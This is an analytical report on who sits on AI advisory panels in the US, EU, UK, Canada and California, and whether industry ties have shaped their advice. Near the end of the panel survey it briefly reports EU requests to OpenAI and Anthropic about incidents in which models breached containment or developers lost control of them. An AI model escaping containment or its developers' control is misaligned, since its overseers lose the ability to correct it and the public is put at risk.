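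The order of voting can also matter. Until 2007, members of FDA committees voted one after another, so the last voters knew how the others had voted, but then the committees switched to simultaneous voting. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares 563 meetings from before and after the switch. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. Members also discussed a wider range of topics and shared the speaking time more equally, perhaps because they could no longer wait to learn from each other's votes. After the switch, a smaller share of the drugs they recommended were eventually withdrawn from the market or given the FDA's boxed warning. The advice seems to have improved, although the 2007 law on conflicts of interest could have contributed.

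Canen and Iaryczower used a statistical model of the committees to compare changes in membership with changes in procedure. In the model, replacing all the members with government scientists, or with researchers from top institutions, often made correct recommendations slightly more likely. Abolishing discussion made correct recommendations less likely, by more than 10 percentage points for eight of the 15 committees. The model's estimates of which products deserved approval are based on the words presenters used at the meetings, so "correct" doesn't mean that a drug later proved safe.

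### From drug votes to AI panels

An FDA committee usually votes on one product, and its members have all seen the same trial results. AI panels deal with open questions, such as how a government should prepare for more capable systems, and they write reports and seldom vote. A member can influence a report by drafting a section or leaving out an option, and that influence wouldn't appear in a voting record.

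Panels that write guidelines for doctors are a closer comparison, because they also have to agree on a text. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2020 review in which guidelines with conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to make favourable recommendations as those without. The uncertainty range was 0.93 to 1.69, so the true effect could be anything from a slight decrease to a large increase.

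Pham-Kanter's finding about exclusive ties carries over only to some AI questions. If a panel is advising on whether one developer may release a particular model, a member who consults for several developers may have fairly balanced interests. If it is advising on a rule for all developers, such as mandatory incident reporting, their interests may coincide, and a tie to four of them is no safer than a tie to one. The FDA also holds meetings on general issues, but Lurie and colleagues left them out of their analysis of votes. Conflicts were more common there, at 34% of appearances compared with 23% at product meetings, and 60% of the declared conflicts came without details, compared with 14%. (The FDA classed the 2005 painkiller meeting as a general one.)

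Li's estimate doesn't apply directly to AI panels either. A company scientist may know things that no outsider can look up, so excluding them could do more harm than excluding a close reviewer at the NIH. But they also have a salary and perhaps shares at stake, which is a stronger motive than wanting one's own field to do well. The NIH reviewers are more like academic AI safety researchers who advise a government on which research to fund. These researchers probably know best which projects are promising, but they probably also overrate the importance of their own field.

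These studies would be hard to repeat on AI panels even if the panels started voting. A 15-member panel that votes on five questions casts 75 votes. If half of its members had company ties and the ties made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 10 percentage points between the two groups more than a third of the time. Pham-Kanter needed thousands of votes to detect an effect of about that size.

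The FDA is producing less new data. Robert Califf, while running the agency, disliked holding what he called a "gladiator vote" on individual products and preferred meetings on general issues, according to Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*. By December 2025 the FDA had cancelled nearly all its committee meetings, a researcher told the Harvard Gazette in *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). The researcher said it had instead convened ad hoc panels on the administration's favourite topics, with apparent intellectual conflicts of interest. A government can therefore bias a panel by choosing members for their opinions.

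## Who sits on AI advisory panels today, and who chose them?

Governments have very different rules about letting companies onto AI panels. The US president can appoint almost anyone to the country's main science council, and in March 2026 Donald Trump chose mostly technology executives. The European Commission cannot appoint an AI company's employee to its scientific panel on AI.

### The US president's science council

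Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) by executive order in January 2025 (The White House, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*). The order allows up to 24 members. Two officials chair the council, and the president appoints the other members from outside the federal government. The order's stated aim is to keep the United States' "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The council advises on subjects such as the economy, workers and national security, but the order doesn't mention the safety of AI systems.

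Trump named the first 13 outside members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in March 2026. Almost all were current or former chief executives of major technology companies (Taylor, *White House Announces PCAST Members*, 2026). The members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The physicist John Martinis was the only university scientist. Nobody on the list worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. The White House promised more appointments soon, and the order establishing the council left room for nine more.

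PCAST's order contains no rule on conflicts of interest, and how far general US law restricts members depends on their legal status. Part-time advisers who serve for their own expertise usually count as "special government employees". A criminal statute bars them from matters that affect their own finances, though officials can grant waivers. The statute doesn't cover people who serve as representatives of an industry. The order refers to both "distinguished individuals and representatives", so it doesn't settle whether Huang would have to sit out the council's discussions of chips. Special government employees on advisory committees normally report their finances in confidence, so the public wouldn't see their interests even if the statute applied. The order also doesn't require the president to follow the council's advice or reply to it.

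PCAST has also had to consider AI safety since October 2026, when a White House task force on AI asked it for a report on AI risk (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report is to cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability". Four officials lead the task force, which has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). PCAST would have expired three weeks before that deadline, but Trump continued it by a further order (Federal Register, 2025).

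The council assessing the risks of AI models was founded to pursue technological dominance, and several of its members build or supply those models. They may assess the risks well, since they know the industry. But the founding order contains no guidance on how to weigh a risk against a technological lead, so critics have no baseline for judging the result.

Another US panel, the National AI Advisory Committee, could have taken on this work. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 told the Secretary of Commerce to set it up, and listed both safety and American competitiveness among its subjects. The first 27 members joined in 2022. It is unclear whether the committee is still active. The task force sent its questions to PCAST instead.

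### The Homeland Security board of 2024

In April 2024, under President Biden, the Department of Homeland Security announced an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and airlines. The department's secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, chose its 22 members. Thirteen were chief executives of companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Of the other nine, five came from civil society, three from government and one from academia.

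In November 2024, after consulting the board, the department published a voluntary framework on what developers, cloud providers and infrastructure operators should each do to keep AI safe. The department had no general power to regulate AI developers, so although an industry-heavy board might be expected to prefer a voluntary framework, a board of professors might have ended up with one too.

The board lasted less than a year. In January 2025 the new administration ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees, and Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the board. No statute required the department to keep it.

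### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act created two advisory bodies, and the European Commission appointed both in June 2026. One, a scientific panel of 60 independent members, advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission lists the panel's main tasks, which do not include competitiveness, as warning of systemic risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate models, and supporting the authorities that monitor the market.

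The European Commission picked the members of the EU's scientific panel of independent experts on AI after an open call, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Each EU country gets between one and three seats if it has suitable applicants. Members recommend a chair by majority vote, and they chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

A member may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This rule applies throughout the two-year term, but there is no waiting period beforehand, and two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. The regulation refers only to a member's own contracts and doesn't specify whether an arrangement between a developer and a member's organisation would count. Another member, Marius Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research,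 which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release.

Applicants also had to declare their interests, on a form that covers much more than the ban does. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) requires them to declare jobs, consulting, advisory posts and research support from the past five years, including support that went to their institution. They must also declare patents, public positions, relatives' interests and current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company. Someone with €9,000 in each of five AI companies could therefore answer "no" to the question about investments, although a final question covers anything else that could be seen as undermining their independence.

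Applicants who declare an interest can still be appointed. Commission officials decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can reject the applicant or exclude them from particular meetings, drafting work or votes. The Commission publishes members' declarations, so outsiders can see what it knew when it appointed them.

The Commission doesn't have to follow the panel's advice, but it has to publish it unless that would reveal confidential information or harm the EU's strategic interests. The panel can also act without being asked. If a majority of all its members agree (31 of 60), it can send the AI Office a formal warning about a model, known as a qualified alert. The Commission may then investigate, but the Act doesn't require it to. If 12 members had to abstain because of ties to the company concerned, an alert might need 31 votes from the remaining 48, or almost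 two-thirds, depending on how the panel's voting rules treat abstentions. A strict approach to conflicts of interest could therefore help the company.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, doubts that the Commission can manage conflicts of interest on the panel. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* says AI companies have spent years setting up think tanks and capturing academia to influence regulators indirectly. ICCL also warns that companies could overturn the Commission's decisions in court if the panel isn't objectively impartial. If so, a company could benefit from a member's industry ties even when that member had voted against it. But ICCL's argument about think tanks and academia would also rule out many of the people who can evaluate a frontier model.

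### The EU's advisory forum and its special envoy

The second EU body, the advisory forum, is for people who represent an interest. The European Commission says it chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants across industry, academia and civil society. They advise on how to carry out the Act, including on technical standards, when the Commission or the board of member states asks. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, but nobody has to adopt its opinions.

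The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial group, between small companies and others. It does not bar members for having a stake in the outcome, which would make little sense for such a forum. It is debatable whether the Commission achieved this balance. ECNL, a non-profit legal centre with a member on the forum, counts 36 organisations registered as non-profits, about a fifth of the total, in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). If balance means half the seats, 87 members would have to be non-commercial, so universities and public bodies would need to fill another 51. Registration is a rough guide to whose interests a member represents, because a trade association can also be a non-profit.

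In November 2026 the members elected one co-chair for each side, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The co-chairs, neither of whom comes from a frontier developer, are Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the digital rights group CDT Europe and Catarina Nunes Santos of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI-based analytics.

Some of the Commission's advisers sit on neither body. In June 2026 it chose Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, to advise it on industrial uses of AI (Haeck, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*). Siemens sells industrial AI software, so Snabe probably couldn't have joined the scientific panel. Four civil society organisations complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The case concerns an alleged conflict of interest and whether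 the Commission followed its own rules on special advisers (European Ombudsman, 2026, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations*). A complaint doesn't show that the rules were broken, or that Snabe's advice has favoured anyone.

### International panels and Britain's advisers

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 from names proposed by the Secretary-General, with the United States voting against. The panel's job is to summarise the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts in a yearly report that doesn't prescribe policy, and governments don't have to act on its findings. Members have to disclose conflicts of interest, but the founding resolution doesn't bar employees of AI companies.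 It allows at most two members from any one organisation and two of any one nationality.

After the first global AI summit, in November 2023, the British government asked Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, to lead the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments don't choose its writers. No treaty or law backs the report, so governments are free to ignore it. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and leaves readers to rank safety against competitiveness.

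At home, Britain has relied more on individual advisers since 2023, when it closed its AI Council, a panel of people from industry, academia and elsewhere. Matt Clifford, a co-founder of the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, advised the prime minister on AI opportunities in the first half of 2025. Later that year Jade Leung, chief technology officer of the government's AI Security Institute and a former OpenAI employee, became the prime minister's AI adviser. A single adviser has no colleagues to object and no votes to analyse, so outsiders are even less likely to detect bias than with a panel.

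### Counting affiliations

The table below counts members of three panels by their main affiliation. Each person counts once, under their current job. Sergey Brin and David Friedberg, whom Taylor lists only with former posts, count under their former companies. A company that trains frontier models counts as a frontier developer even if it also sells cloud computing. Microsoft counts as a supplier because in 2024 it depended mainly on OpenAI's models. PCAST's two co-chairs are not in the count, since they sit on the council by virtue of their government posts. (One of them, David Sacks, is also a venture capitalist.)

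| Main affiliation | PCAST, outside members named in March 2026 | Homeland Security board, April 2024 | EU scientific panel, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Chip, server or cloud supplier | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Investor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other industry | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Academia | 1 | 1 | More than 30 |
| Civil society | 0 | 5 | Fewer than 30, together with government |
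| Government | 0 | 3 | Included in the line above |
| Total | 13 | 22 | 60 |
| All industry | 12 | 13 | 0 |
| All industry, if academics with company funding, equity or part-time posts count too | 13 | 14 | Between 0 and the number of academics |

The EU figures are approximate because they rest on the Commission's own description. The Commission describes most members as academics and says the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Mantas Mazeika, for example, works for the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit (CAIS, 2026).

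The last line of the table counts one academic on each American panel as industry instead. Martinis co-founded Qolab, which develops quantum computers. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, the academic on the Homeland Security board, co-founded the AI company World Labs in 2024. Neither change matters much, because companies already had a majority. Even if Trump filled PCAST's nine remaining seats with professors, 12 of the 22 outside members would come from industry.

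The same change of rule could greatly alter industry's share of the EU panel. Suppose five of its academics have company grants of their own and another 25 work at institutions that have taken such grants. Industry has 8% of the seats if only the first group counts as industry, and 50% if both groups do. The published declarations should allow someone to work out the real figures, but they would still have to decide which rule is fair, since a professor whose colleague has a Google grant isn't in the same position as one who earns a Google salary.

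Some ties don't appear in any public record. The EU declarations leave out funding from more than five years ago, and members don't have to list shareholdings below the threshold. The declarations also can't show later payments of the kind many FDA advisers received. The public can't normally see even the current interests of PCAST members.

The categories also hide some connections. Oklo, the nuclear power company whose chief executive sits on PCAST, counts as "other industry", but Sam Altman chaired its board until 2025. Google has invested in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, another company with a seat, and has agreed to buy its electricity. Oklo and Commonwealth both stand to gain if AI developers build more data centres. But the 12 industry members don't all have the same interests. Nvidia and AMD could lose sales from any limit on the computing power developers use, whereas a large developer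 might accept strict rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow.

### Does the type of panel explain the difference?

Whether a panel advises on strategy or science may partly explain whether it attracts executives or academics. A government that wants its companies to win a technological race has a reason to consult the people who run them, but it also has a reason to keep their employees off a panel that helps to police those companies.

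But earlier versions of PCAST were also strategy panels, and academics usually dominated them. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* counts seven academic scientists among the 13 members in Trump's first term and 19 academic researchers among the 28 under Biden, excluding chairs. Every PCAST since 2001 except Trump's two has had at least ten academics. The change in 2026 therefore reflects the president's choices more than the type of panel.

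Previous presidents also chose different industry members, who Taylor notes were mostly chief technology officers and heads of research. Li's study of grant reviewers supports accepting some bias in return for inside knowledge, and the case for doing so is probably stronger for these people than for chief executives. A head of research can explain how a model behaves in testing, while a chief executive usually knows less about that and owns more shares.

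### Influence that seats don't measure

A company's share of the seats is a poor guide to how much it influences the advice. According to Scientific American, subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff at a federally funded research institute in Washington largely prepare its reports. A researcher there who drafts the chapter on model control may affect the advice more than a billionaire member who attends two meetings, although the billionaire may be able to call the president. Developers without a seat can also give their views, since the White House task force has announced that it will consult them directly.

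The timing of appointments can matter as much as membership, because seats for non-profits have no effect until they are filled. The Commission took nine months after applications closed to select the EU advisory forum. ECNL complains that this left civil society without a structured way to comment in early 2026 on guidelines for high-risk AI systems and on a package of changes to AI law.

Members can also share an outlook that is unrelated to their employers. Ten of the 60 people on the EU's scientific panel belong to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers, according to ELLIS (2026). Five are current or former members of a single Cambridge research centre. Bengio sits on the panel and leads the *International AI Safety Report*, so agreement between the panel and the report may be weaker confirmation than it looks. Europe has a limited number of experts on frontier AI,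 so many of them are bound to know each other. Even so, a count of employers would miss this kind of bias.

A panel that excludes companies still depends on them for evidence. In autumn 2026 the EU panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information about recent incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the AI Office sent the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic and asked them to list every case in which a model had breached containment.

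## Has the advice of AI panels moved in the companies' favour?

Membership lists show who had a chance to influence a panel, but not whether they did. Finding that out requires comparing drafts of the advice and identifying who wanted each change. Journalists and campaign groups have done some of this for two European bodies. There is less evidence for a US commission, a Canadian task force and a Californian working group. None of the five cases fully meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, though parts of one come close.

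### Europe's missing red lines

In 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and then policy recommendations. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, 23 of the group's 52 members came from companies such as Google, Nokia and IBM. With lobbying associations included, industry held 26 seats, or half. Four members were experts in ethics.

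Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. The final guidelines of April 2019 do not contain the terms "red lines" or "non-negotiable". They refer instead to "tensions" between principles, which developers should weigh and document.

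Metzinger says that numerous industry representatives pushed for the deletion. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC names one of them as Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby association Digitaleurope. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Metzinger and Pachl had both lost the argument, so they aren't neutral witnesses, but they agree on what happened. Metzinger (2019) had already complained of industry's dominance before the guidelines came out, in slides for a European Parliament event in March.

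Another deletion should make one careful about inferring who wanted what. A section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become independent of people, also disappeared. Companies might well have wanted that, but the pressure that Klöver and Fanta describe came from two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who threatened to withdraw if it stayed. (Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on ethics, so a determined critic could blame industry for this as well.)

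A more innocent explanation for the loss of the red lines is that the guidelines were voluntary and bans belong in law. The group's later conduct fits this explanation. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, when half of its members still came from industry, the group backed rules that depend on the level of risk, as Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reports, and asked governments to ban the mass scoring of individuals.

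The effect on policy is also doubtful. When the Commission published its own plans in February 2020, some of the group's ethics experts complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals. The AI Act of 2024 banned certain forms of social scoring, and since August 2026 chatbots have had to tell users they are talking to an AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). So at least two of the four red lines became law in some form.

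Metzinger would say that the companies gained from the delay. He calls it "ethics washing" when companies prolong an ethical debate to postpone legislation. The group suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018, but Klöver and Fanta say it did so because it feared missing the deadline for the guidelines.

### Eric Schmidt's commission

The US Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its members included Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the heads of Oracle and Amazon Web Services. CNBC found that Schmidt made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while he was chair. His financial disclosure ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of the other commissioners, and the public never saw it, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

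CNBC found no indication that Schmidt had broken any ethics rule or law, and noted that the commission was by design a group of industry participants. In their *Joint Written Testimony* to Congress (Schmidt, Work and colleagues, 2021), Schmidt and three other commissioners described its members more broadly, as a diverse group that included academics as well as technologists and executives.

This commission clearly influenced policy. Its final report of March 2021 called for much more federal spending on AI, and EPIC says that many of its recommendations affected legislation almost immediately. But the case against Schmidt rests on his investments rather than on evidence that he changed any passage of the report. A sincere belief in AI's importance would explain both his advice and his investments. In the report's opening *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work warn that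 Americans had not yet grappled with how profoundly AI would affect their economy, security and welfare. Anyone who believed this would want the government to spend more on AI, and would probably also invest in it.

In 2019 Schmidt's private foundation made a $17 million investment that Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry* counts among his ties to Chinese AI. He was warning Americans about China's AI at the time, and a harsher US policy towards China would have put such an investment at risk. The investment may show hypocrisy, but it hardly shows that he shaped the advice to suit his portfolio.

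Schmidt kept his influence after the commission closed. He set up a private successor with the commission's vice chair and executive director, and a Schmidt fund pays for it. EPIC notes that the successor has published a blog post describing protective AI regulation as "virtue signaling".

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act left many details of developers' duties to a voluntary code, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to write it. They were drafters more than advisers, but like an advisory panel they could not make rules, and the Commission and the member states had to approve their text. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists independence, "including absence of financial interests", among the reasons they were chosen, so a count of seats would have shown no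 industry influence.

Companies also had access to the drafters through special workshops for developers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the invitation list. Most of the other participants, about 1,000 in all, were limited to crowded online meetings, where they submitted questions in advance and reacted with emojis. The European Commission promised in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* to share the minutes of the developers' workshops with everyone, but participants told the investigators that they never received them.

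The Commission denied any "structural favouring". Its spokesman said that all participants could engage through the same channels (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which offers dedicated workshops to developers and member states but says only that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society to some. Google, however, complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the developers.

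There is a reasonable case for separate workshops, since developers would have to carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said one could see the arrangement as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society.

The drafts show what the drafters changed:

| Provision | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Who wanted the change |
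| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Compulsory to assess | Optional | Not on the list of specified risks, but developers must consider it when looking for others | Google and Microsoft wanted it to be optional |
| Copyright checks on datasets from third parties | "Due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to get information | Deleted | Developers at first, later critics of all kinds |
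| Publishing a copyright policy | Compulsory | Encouraged | Encouraged | Unclear |
| Obeying newer kinds of machine-readable copyright opt-out | "Best efforts" | "Best efforts" | Firm commitment | Rights holders and the digital rights group COMMUNIA |

The change on discrimination is the best evidence of company influence in any of the five cases. Google and Microsoft each sent governments a lobbying paper that asked for the change in identical words, and the next draft included it. The identical wording suggests that they coordinated or that both copied from a trade association.

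This doesn't establish that the drafters moved discrimination because the companies asked. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and the drafters seem to have reasoned that discrimination doesn't qualify because weak models discriminate too. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a protest letter from civil society groups, disputes that reason and two others that it says people gave for the change. One was that building on safety frameworks companies already used would make compliance easy, and the other was that companies building products on top of a model were better placed to deal with such risks.

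*Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) explains that the politicians who had negotiated the Act also rejected the legal argument, because they held that a risk can be systemic simply because very many people use the model. The paper also reports that a participant at a workshop for civil society justified lighter duties by saying that Europe might otherwise miss out on AI innovation. If the drafters agreed, we can't tell from the drafts whether they were using their own judgement to weigh competitiveness against safety or may have absorbed the companies' favourite argument.

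Some of the copyright changes favoured the companies and others did not. COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) says the drafters considered dropping the checks on datasets because every category of stakeholder had criticised them. The drafters dropped an earlier proposal to filter models' outputs after heavy criticism from both developers and civil society. They strengthened the copyright chapter in the final version. According to the law firm Freshfields' guide, *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, firm commitments replaced "best efforts" throughout. COMMUNIA still regretted the loss of public disclosure.

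#### Consultants, late meetings and the threat not to sign

The European Commission hired three organisations to support the drafting of the EU's AI Code. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that these organisations prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. All three had ties to developers. Microsoft had given Wavestone, the lead consultancy, a partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The think tank CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. There were many comments to summarise, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, but nobody has presented an example of a slanted summary. Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Wavestone cited its customers' privacy and wouldn't say which tasks it had done,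 and the other two didn't reply to the investigators.

Developers got more access towards the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) say in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that leading US companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, members of the European Parliament complained that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant late changes.

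Nemitz and Oueslati also point out that developers could extract concessions without persuading anyone, by threatening not to sign the code. They had this leverage because the code was voluntary and some officials measured its success by how many big companies signed it. The Commission could have countered such threats by making the code generally valid, which didn't require any signatures.

The companies did not get everything they wanted. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, welcomes several improvements but still says parts of the draft are overly complex and go beyond what the Act requires. A trade association made much the same complaint about the final text. Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, said developers had won important concessions but Parliament's negotiators had saved important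 protections for fundamental rights and copyright. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters acknowledge "difficult trade-offs" and call the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

Developers very probably influenced parts of the third draft, but the published evidence consists mainly of requests that succeeded, so it doesn't show how much. Measuring their influence would require a list of everything they asked for, including what the drafters refused, and a similar list for civil society. If Google made 50 requests, for example, getting five of them would suggest much less influence than getting 45.

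### Canada's thirty-day sprint

In September 2025 the Canadian government announced an AI Strategy Task Force as part of a 30-day "national sprint" to update its AI strategy. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, called the 27 members "skewed towards industry voices and the adoption of AI technologies" in The Canadian Press' *Experts say Ottawa's new AI task force is skewed towards industry* (2025). The government said in *AI Strategy Task Force* that the members came from industry, academia and civil society and would consult their networks on set themes.

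As with co-nomination in Britain, the result depends on who the members know. An executive who asks around for views on AI adoption will hear mainly from other people who sell or buy AI.

About 40 organisations and more than 120 individuals signed an open letter against the sprint. They wanted the deadline moved to 2 February 2026 and a more representative task force, according to Centre for Free Expression's *CFE joins call for Carney government to implement better consultation* (2025). The signatories refused to take part and planned a separate "People's Consultation on AI" (Citizen Lab, 2025). Another coalition instead campaigned for a civil society council alongside the task force (Future of Good, *Canada's AI Task Force needs a Civil Society and Communities council*).

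The signatories called the consultation a facade for a "preordained agenda". If they were right, the government had settled its direction before it appointed the task force, so the members can't have determined it. The complaints about who sat on the task force and how little time the public had don't show that companies changed the advice. The boycott also left the official record with fewer critical submissions. Greenpeace faced the same problem when it left the Zero Emissions Platform.

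### California's working group

California is a useful contrast because its panel's origins and membership made it look likely to go easy on companies. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed. He then asked three scholars to lead a working group on what the state should do instead. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had co-founded an AI company that year and had publicly criticised the bill.

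The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and finished in June. Its final text, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), kept the draft's main recommendations. It recommended more transparency from developers, outside assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents. State senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, used the report to revise a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

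Lawmakers did weaken the bill on one point, but only after the panel had finished. In September they removed a requirement for outside audits, as TechCrunch reported in *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* (2025). Technology companies had opposed such audits before. A company that can influence a governor or a legislature directly doesn't need to influence a panel, and a critic could argue that the bigger shift came with the veto of SB 1047, before the panel existed, since that bill would have gone further on audits and liability.

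### Grading the five cases

| Case | Did the advice move towards companies? | Did companies ask for it? | Main rival explanation | What the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU expert group | Yes, on red lines | Yes, according to two members | Bans belong in law, not in voluntary guidelines | Influence on the text, little lasting effect on policy |
| US commission | No shift documented | No request documented | Sincere belief in the importance of AI | A conflict of interest, with influence only suspected |
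| EU code of practice | Partly, though some changes went against companies | Yes, in lobby papers | The drafters' reading of the Act, or concern for competitiveness | Probable influence on parts of the text |
| Canadian task force | No shift documented | No request documented | The government had already chosen its direction | Suspicion only |
| Californian working group | No, but lawmakers later weakened the bill | Not of the panel, as far as is known | Ordinary bargaining in the legislature | No influence on the advice shown |

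These five cases can't show how often companies succeed. The two European ones are well documented because insiders complained and someone leaked lobby papers. A panel whose members all shared the industry's outlook would have produced no such complaints or leaks.

### The charge that safety rules serve the leaders

Some critics worry that companies weaken rules, while others fear that the leading developers call for strict safety rules to burden their rivals, as in Stigler's theory.

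In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading labs and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and a co-chair of PCAST, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

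Sacks's charge is plausible for rules with a fixed cost. If outside testing cost $20 million per model, testing one model would take 0.1% of revenue at a developer with revenue of $20 billion and half at a start-up with revenue of $40 million. But legislators can exempt small companies, and recent rules on frontier AI mostly do. California's SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. The EU code's drafters assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow its safety chapter, and urged the Commission to keep the number small.

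The effect of Amodei's waiting period would depend on how legislators wrote it. Suppose one developer is 60 days ahead of its nearest rival and the wait is 75 days. If the rival also has to wait after reaching the same level, the leader keeps its 60-day lead. If the wait applies only to models stronger than any that came before, the rival can start using its own model on day 60, 15 days before the leader can.

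A rule can also serve incumbents and the public at once. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard example, laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close. Whether the Baptists were right doesn't depend on whether the bootleggers profited. Similarly, Anthropic might gain from outside testing, which is a reason to examine the details of the proposal, but that doesn't settle whether frontier models need outside testing.

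Opponents of regulation can also easily make the accusation of capture, because almost any rule that a large company supports will help that company somehow. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups have their own reasons to oppose costly rules. As with Amodei, his position doesn't make him wrong.

Companies' responses to draft rules are better evidence of what they want than their general statements. When the EU drafted a strict code, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that it went beyond the AI Act. They would be expected to welcome such a code if strict rules mainly benefited incumbents. A company can also sincerely want regulation and still lobby for the version least burdensome to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for licensing of powerful models in May 2023. The following month, *OpenAI Lobbied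 the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (TIME, 2023) reported that the company had pressed for lighter treatment of general-purpose systems in the Act.

### When a company proposes the yardstick

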